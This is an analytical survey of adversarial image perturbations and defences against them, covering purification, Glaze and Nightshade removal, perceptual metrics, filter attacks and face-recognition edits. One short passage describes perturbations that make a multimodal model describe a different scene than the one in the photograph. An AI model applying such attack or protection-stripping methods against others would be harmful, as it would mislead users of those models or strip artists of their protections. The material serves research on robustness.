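Blurring is the simplest method. Replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 block reduces a fine checkerboard to a ninth of its strength and random static to about a third, but hardly changes broad shapes. In Carlini and Wagner's test of a blurring defence, 80% of the weakest adversarial examples no longer fooled the classifier. But a blur followed by a network is itself a network, so attackers can compute perturbations for the combination. When Carlini and Wagner did this, the average perturbation was no larger than without the blur.

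JPEG compression and feature squeezing both use rounding. JPEG splits the picture into small blocks, uses the discrete cosine transform to express each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave, usually more coarsely at high frequencies. Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, simplifies the picture, for example by allowing fewer colour levels. It then compares the classifier's outputs before and after, and a large difference suggests an attack.

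Rounding can erase a small change in a pixel value or enlarge it. Suppose squeezing leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0 to 255 scale. Values of 100 and 104 both round to 102, so a change of 4 disappears. But 109 rounds to 102 and 113 rounds to 119, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 17. If the original values are spread evenly between levels, a change of 4 crosses a rounding boundary 4 times out of 17, and the average change after rounding is still 4. In that case, rounding does not, on average, reduce the perturbation's effect on a classifier that adds up small effects from many pixels.

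Rounding can remove a small perturbation when most original values are close to a level. For example, the high-frequency waves in a smooth photograph have strengths close to zero, and JPEG rounds them to zero with or without a small perturbation. Low-frequency waves are stronger and more varied, so the effect of a perturbation on them tends to survive. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that low-frequency attacks worked well against defences that had resisted ordinary ones.

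These methods have performed poorly in adaptive tests. Tramèr cites work by He and colleagues as evidence that most simple defences, including denoising, compression and randomness, are ineffective. Feature squeezing is also among the 12 detectors with implausibly good results. Its claimed accuracy on ImageNet was at least 67% for an L2 budget of 1.0, compared with 54% for the best classifier at a budget of 0.5.

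### Purifying with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification relies on a much more detailed model of natural images. It adds random noise to the picture to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Because the diffusion model learned from natural images, it should restore the object without restoring the perturbation.

Noise hides a perturbation less well than it appears to, however. Suppose an attack changes every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 out of 255, and the purifier adds noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. At each pixel the noise is about eight times as strong as the perturbation. But someone who knew the original picture and the perturbation $\delta$ could compare all 3,072 values at once. Given a noisy picture that is equally likely to contain the perturbation or not, they would guess correctly with probability

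$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.74}{0.5}\right) > 99.9\%$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The noise averages out over the pixels, while the perturbation adds up. For a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5, the probability is about 84%, so noise hides small L2 perturbations better.

Purification can still work, because the diffusion model has no information about the perturbation and may treat what is left of it as noise. But its success then depends on how the diffusion model responds to that remainder, since the noise hasn't destroyed the pattern. A perturbation computed for the classifier alone may have little effect on the diffusion model. An adaptive attacker would look for one that works against both, as Carlini and Wagner did with the blur.

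The random noise also makes purifiers difficult to test. Two runs on the same picture give different results, so an attack based on a single run may fail even if the purifier isn't robust. Carlini and Wagner had the same difficulty with the detector that randomly switches off parts of the network. Attacks that averaged over the randomness also greatly lowered the accuracy of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier, which adds noise to its input. A convincing test of a purifier therefore needs attacks that target the whole process and average over many runs.

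### Perturbations that protect artworks

Artists also use perturbations to stop image generators from learning from their work. Glaze alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns a different style. Nightshade aims to make a model associate a word with the wrong thing, for example by giving pictures of dogs some features of cats. The artist adds the perturbation before publishing the picture, and a model may train on it months or years later.

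Here the artist wants the perturbation to survive, and the developer of the image generator wants to detect or remove it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) studied both tools with LightShed, a network that tries to reconstruct the perturbation in a picture. LightShed measures the entropy of the reconstruction, which is zero if all its values are the same and rises as they become more varied. It flags the picture if the entropy exceeds about 0.07, and cleans it by subtracting the reconstruction.

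Martin and colleagues prepared four versions of each of nine pictures: the original, one with Glaze, one with Nightshade and one with both. In LightShed's internal representation, versions of the same picture clustered together, but the clean and protected versions formed separate groups within each cluster. The perturbations therefore left the content identifiable in the representation while adding a consistent trace.

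They also report that the perturbations follow the picture's structure, with changes concentrated along the frequencies and directions already strong in the picture. Two of their methods make this look more certain than it is. They subtracted the logarithm of the original's spectrum from that of the protected version. A change of 10 hardly affects the logarithm of a wave with a strength of 1,000, but it greatly affects that of a wave with a strength of 1. Even plain static would therefore leave an outline of the picture's spectrum in the result. A comparison with static of equal strength would show how much of the pattern comes from the tools.

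In the other test, Martin and colleagues blacked out one patch of the original at a time and measured the average difference from the protected version. Blacking out a bright patch creates a large difference whatever the perturbation looks like. If the perturbation changes a patch of brightness 0.8 by 0.02, nearly all of the difference comes from the brightness. This explains why their maps for a simple shaded cube looked almost identical for both tools and highlighted its brightly lit faces.

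Martin and colleagues report that LightShed flagged 50.0% of cases for Glaze, 93.8% for Nightshade and 100% for the two combined. These rates probably describe patterns taken from the tools and added through masks to one base picture, not a collection of protected artworks. They appear beside results for artificial noise, in a test that combined six kinds of noise with six masks and eight strengths, making 288 pictures, or 48 for each kind of noise. The rates of 50.0% and 93.8% match 24 and 45 out of 48.

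In the same test, LightShed flagged 77.1% of the pictures with ordinary random noise, a higher share than for Glaze, but none with random noise enlarged four times. LightShed therefore also responds to noise that neither tool made, and could perhaps mistake a grainy artwork for a protected one. Martin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for clean artworks alongside these figures. The enlarged-noise result suggests that a perturbation unlike those LightShed learned from could go undetected, but such blotchy noise may not protect an artwork at all.

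Other ways of removing protection resemble diffusion purification. Martin and colleagues describe noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to an artwork and then uses a model to produce a clean, sharper version. It works best on flat, smoothly shaded pictures, because rough textures help hide the perturbation. For some kinds of art, people could not reliably tell the cleaned pictures from unprotected originals. IMPRESS searches for a similar picture that an image generator can reproduce well. It partly removes Glaze's perturbations, though researchers disagree about how well it works in practice.

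Perturbations that protect artwork are easier to detect and remove than those in Carlini and Wagner's tests because the artist has to act first. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier can study the detector and then choose a perturbation that evades it. An artist can't change a picture that others have already copied, while a developer can train a new detector on the protection tool's output. LightShed's training included perturbations like those Glaze and Nightshade produce, and applying both tools to the same picture made the protection easier to detect.

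## What do attackers gain by giving perturbations image structure?

Attackers usually want perturbations that people don't notice and that fool models they can't inspect. Making a perturbation follow the content of the photograph can help with both, because busy areas hide changes and different models rely on many of the same visible parts of an object. Some attackers instead change something meaningful in the image, such as the age of a face. These changes can alter pixels far more than an ordinary perturbation does, so comparing the two requires a better measure of what people see than pixel differences.

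### Why pixel norms measure visibility poorly

Suppose a picture consists of vertical grey stripes four pixels wide, alternating in brightness between 100 and 150 on the 0 to 255 scale. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes a quarter of the pixels by 50. Faint noise might instead change every pixel by +8 or −8 at random. The shift has an L-infinity norm of 50 and a root-mean-square change, which is proportional to the L2 norm, of 25. For the noise, both values are 8. The shift is much larger by both measures, although it leaves the stripes looking the same.

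Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested how well people notice when a photograph is shifted by a few pixels. They showed 30 people pairs of photographs side by side, each 256 pixels wide, and told them that one might be shifted. People called identical pairs "the same" 93.3% of the time, compared with 80.7% for pairs with a one-pixel shift and 26.7% for pairs with a five-pixel shift. A one-pixel shift is therefore hard to see but not quite invisible. Ghildyal and Liu also cite a test by Azulay and Weiss in which a one-pixel shift changed a classifier's top label for 30% of 1,000 photographs.

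Limits on pixel norms can also be too loose. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can change what people see while the norm of the change stays small. For example, erasing two short strokes can turn an 8 into a 3.

### Structural, colour and learned distances

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two pictures by their average brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which measures whether light and dark fall in the same places:

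$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical patches score 1. With the usual constants, the noisy stripes score 0.95 and the shifted stripes only 0.52. SSIM also gets this example wrong because it still compares pixels at the same position.

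Colour distance has the same limitation. Equal changes to the red, green and blue values aren't equally visible, so this measure converts each pixel to coordinates in which equal distances look about equally different. In CIELAB, a common choice of coordinates, the shift changes a quarter of the pixels by about 20 units of lightness, while the noise changes every pixel by about 3.

Learned distances compare the responses of a neural network instead. The most widely used is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Richard Zhang and others introduced in 2018. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a simple version:

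$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ lists the network's hidden activations for image $x$, rescaled so that no position or layer dominates because its values are large or numerous. Later layers respond to shapes that cover many pixels, so a small shift should change their activations less.

Ghildyal and Liu tested this on a dataset in which people had judged which of two distorted pictures was closer to an original. They shifted both distorted pictures and counted how often a measure reversed its ranking. The table includes their modified LPIPS. It also includes PIM, a measure from *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) trained using neighbouring video frames.

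| Measure | Agreement with people | Rankings reversed by a one-pixel shift, 256-pixel pictures | The same, 64-pixel pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 62.9% | 3.6% | 12.3% |
| SSIM | 61.4% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
| LPIPS | 68.6% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| PIM | 67.5% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Modified LPIPS | 70.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

LPIPS matches human judgments more often than the pixel-based measures do, but it is only slightly steadier on the larger pictures. The last column is harder to interpret because a one-pixel shift in a 64-pixel picture is proportionally as large as a four-pixel shift in a 256-pixel one. People noticed a four-pixel shift about two thirds of the time, so some reversals on the small pictures are responses to visible shifts.

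Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on adversarial examples by showing people an original and an altered photograph for one second each, with a short blank between them, and asking whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. An earlier behavioural experiment, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that pixel norms, SSIM and distances between network activations all failed to match the point at which people first notice a change. One likely reason for the contrast is that Laidlaw and colleagues correlated averages over many pictures, which hides variation between individual pictures. A measure can therefore rank attacks well but predict poorly whether someone will notice a particular perturbation.

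Learned distances also rely on neural networks, so attackers can fool them. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines perturbations that people can't see but that reverse a metric's ranking of two pictures by their distance from the original.

### Hiding changes in texture and colour

Changes are easier to hide in grass or fur than in a clear sky, because the existing variation masks them. SSIM captures this effect. The noise that left the stripes with a score of 0.95 would lower the score of a uniform grey patch to 0.48. An attacker who puts most of the change into textured areas can therefore use a perturbation with a larger pixel norm without making it more visible.

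How evenly the change is spread also matters. Shirian and colleagues' more spread-out L1 perturbations for ImageNet had lower LPIPS distances from the original images at selected limits, although they warn that this doesn't prove people can't see the perturbations.

Other attacks aren't designed to keep the change small. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes one attack that recolours parts of a photograph and another that alters its texture. In each trial of a test with 598 people, a participant saw an original and its altered version for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. Participants chose the recoloured version 47.6% of the time and the retextured version 43.3%, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell which was real.

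A realistic change can conceal an attack even when the change is visible. If an attack turns a red car blue, anyone who sees both pictures will notice the difference, but someone who sees only the blue car has no reason to be suspicious. An attacker who submits only the altered picture may therefore just need it to look realistic.

### Turning a photograph into its own perturbation

In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) made perturbations that consist only of a filtered version of the photograph. They had noticed that maps of the pixels a network relies on often resemble a simple drawing of the photograph's edges, so they tried using edges as perturbations.

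Warnecke and Rieck's filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours in a 3 by 3 block, and the attack adds the result to the photograph. The filter uses the same few weights at every pixel of every photograph. Warnecke and Rieck chose these weights to cause as many errors as possible on a set of training photographs. Applying the filter then requires no further access to the network.

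The perturbations mostly look like colourless versions of the original photograph. Some pick out the pattern of a shirt, while in other pictures the changes look scattered. They resemble the photograph because a filter multiplies the strength of each wave that makes up the photograph by a fixed number, so it can't add a wave that the photograph lacks. If the filter's weights are symmetric, as most of the learned ones roughly were, each wave also keeps its position or swaps light for dark, so edges stay in place. The perturbations are image-like because they depict the source photograph, not the class that the network will wrongly predict.

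Edges alone didn't make a strong attack. When Warnecke and Rieck subtracted the output of a standard edge detector from the photographs, the results were no better overall than with random noise: worse on VGG-13, about equal on ResNet-50 and slightly better on Inception v3. Learning the weights from just 100 photographs raised the success rate on VGG-13 from 27% to 56%. With 1,000 photographs, the rates for the other two networks were two and three times those of the edge detector. (For 3 by 3 filters overall, Warnecke and Rieck give a range of 30% to 80% in one place and 45% to 94% in another.)

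Reaching these figures requires large pixel changes. For most tests, Warnecke and Rieck fixed the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of average pixel change, at 20 decibels, or a root-mean-square change of about 25 levels out of 255. By comparison, changing every value by 16 levels would give 24 decibels. They acknowledge that blurring is visible in places at 20 decibels, but describe the perturbations at 30 decibels, or about 8 levels, as imperceptible.

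The wrong labels suggest that the filters add a texture to the image. At 30 decibels, 39.1% of the successful attacks on ResNet-50 with a 5 by 5 filter produced the label "window screen". The same label dominated the errors from one of the striped patterns that Co and colleagues generated without using a network. Exaggerating the finest detail in a photograph could plausibly produce a fine mesh like a window screen's.

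The filters also transfer well between networks. At 20 decibels, a filter learned on one network was 69% to 102% as successful on another network as the filter learned for that network. At 30 decibels, the range was 50% to 102%. A filter has so few weights that it can encode little that is specific to one network. This transfer doesn't depend on recognisable objects, since the filter is the same whatever object the image shows.

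### Multimodal models

Multimodal models can answer questions about pictures in words. An attacker may want such a model to describe a scene other than the one in the photograph. The perturbation must then affect the model somewhat as a picture of the target scene would, but it needn't look like that scene to people.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) shows amplified perturbations for three pairs of source and target images. The perturbations from the paper's own method were concentrated on informative parts of the source, such as a parrot's plumage and beak and the texture of a butterfly's wings. Those from two 2025 methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, were less concentrated there. A perturbation's visible pattern can therefore follow the source image even when the attack makes a model describe the target.

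The concentration is partly by design, because the method allows larger changes in the regions that most influence a model's answers. Three examples are also too few to show how typical the pattern is. The perturbations are only slightly better concealed. Their average signal-to-noise ratio was 30.2 decibels, compared with 29.8 for M-Attack and 29.6 for FOA-Attack, so the root-mean-square change was about 4% to 7% smaller.

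Such a perturbation might look like a picture of a parrot because of where the changes are, but we can tell little about their effect from this resemblance. Only a recognition test could show whether people can also see the target in it.

### Ageing, lighting and pose

Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, studied image changes with an obvious meaning. Face-recognition models compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. The BoundStyle attack edits one photograph so that the model no longer matches it to another of the same person. It changes the list of numbers from which an image generator, StyleGAN3, reconstructs the face. A budget limits the L2 norm of the change to this list rather than the change to the pixels.

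BoundStyle's perturbations are smooth. More than 90% of their energy was within a radius of about 15 in the Fourier spectrum, compared with about 30 for DiffPrivate, an attack based on a diffusion model. Simple filters such as blurring and JPEG compression hardly weakened BoundStyle but made DiffPrivate much less effective. This suggests that DiffPrivate relies partly on fine noise.

Shapira and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find the main directions of the edits. The first component made faces look older, with thinner hair and more beard. The second changed the lighting and nose shape, and the third made faces look younger and smoother. The fourth turned the head, and the fifth slightly changed face width.

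This is the clearest case of a perturbation people can describe in words. But the generator was trained to produce faces, so nearly any change to its input will look like a change to a face. The result shows which facial changes are effective against the model, but not that an attack free to change any pixel would produce them. Shapira and colleagues also named the components themselves, after looking at the five faces that best matched each one.

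BoundStyle transferred better than DiffPrivate. On average, its success rate on other models was 76% of its rate on the attacked model for one collection of faces and 86% for another, compared with 43% and 68% for DiffPrivate. This fits the idea that visible content transfers because different models rely on it. A simpler possibility is that the edits make the face look like a different person, in which case every good model should stop matching it to the original.

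To choose sensible budgets, Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people to judge pairs of faces. The table compares the participants' answers with the average accuracy of seven undefended models, calculated from the published results for the two collections, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and VGG-Face.

| BoundStyle budget | People | Models, LFW | Models, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 85% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
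| 1 | 64.8% | 93.1% | 81.3% |
| 1.5 | 57.3% | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 45.8% | 37.1% |

At every budget, people recognised fewer of the edited faces than the models did. The comparison isn't exact, because people saw a random mixture from both collections and decided for themselves how alike two faces had to be to match, while the models' threshold allowed 1% false matches. People are also poor at matching strangers' faces, as the 85% shows. Still, even the smallest budget lowered people's recognition rate by about 20 percentage points, which means that much of BoundStyle's success comes from edits that also mislead people. The principal components come from the largest budget, at which people rejected two thirds of the true matches.

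### Training against perceptual distances

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the usual pixel budget in adversarial training with an LPIPS budget, so each altered picture $\tilde{x}$ has to stay within an LPIPS distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde{x},x)\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)\Big]$$

They hoped this would protect against many kinds of faint change, including kinds absent from training. They tested it on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks: L-infinity, L2, changes to the waves used in JPEG compression, slight warping, and recolouring. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks against some of these attacks, against all five together, and against the strongest LPIPS-bounded attack that Laidlaw and colleagues designed. A picture counts towards "all five" only if the network classifies it correctly under each of the five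 attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

LPIPS training gave much broader protection than training with a pixel norm, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 16.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the best LPIPS-trained network was 27.8% accurate against all the tested attacks together, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on the worst of those attacks for each picture. However, the second network was more accurate on unaltered pictures, at 84.0% compared with 71.6%.

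The last column of the table shows that the LPIPS-trained network from Laidlaw and colleagues withstood the matching attack on only 2.4% of images. The attack's strength was chosen to make it about as visible to people as the other attacks. The training therefore protects against many kinds of faint change, but far from all of them.

Shapira and colleagues used the same strategy for faces, but with the generator's space instead of LPIPS. Their defence, STYLEAT, trains a face-recognition model on three-step versions of BoundStyle and ordinary pixel perturbations. On LFW it raised a ResNet's accuracy from 70.8% to 84.3% at a budget of 2 and from 39.5% to 50.7% at a budget of 3, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered faces. Against DiffPrivate, which the training didn't include, accuracy at the largest budget rose from 33.8% to 47.2%.

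The gains were smaller on VGG-Face, where accuracy rose from 59.6% to 65.4% at a budget of 2 and from 34.6% to 35.3% at a budget of 3. Training on pixel perturbations made almost no difference against BoundStyle, which agrees with Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that robustness to one kind of change often does not carry over to another.

The tests also used only pairs of photographs of the same person. A model trained to overlook changes in age and facial shape might also be more likely to match two different people after an edit. Shapira and colleagues kept false matches at 1% on unaltered photographs but didn't test impersonation attempts.

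### When is it a different picture?

Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish two definitions of an attack. A perceptual attack makes a change that people can't see, so the correct label stays the same. An unrestricted attack can make any change, as long as people and the classifier give the altered picture different labels. If a car is recoloured blue and a network calls it a toaster, the picture is an adversarial example under the unrestricted definition, even if people notice the new colour. A lemon turned green is a harder case, because people may reasonably call it a lime.

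For categories like these, we have to settle the question by what people see in the altered picture, as we do for the perturbations from robust models that made people see a different animal.

Identity is different because it depends on who was in front of the camera. A passport gate that rejects someone because they have aged or changed their appearance with make-up is wrong, even if most onlookers would also reject them. But a digital edit can produce a face that belongs to nobody, and then it is unclear why a model should match it to the original person. Some people make such edits to avoid being recognised. Shapira and colleagues note that models trained with their defence still recognise many of these faces, which improves security but reduces privacy.

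Average accuracies can't distinguish the two cases, because people and models may fail on different pictures. A clearer test would record people's answers for each altered picture and count a model's error as adversarial only if people still answered correctly. At a BoundStyle budget of 1, that would exclude about a third of the edited pairs, regardless of the model's answers.
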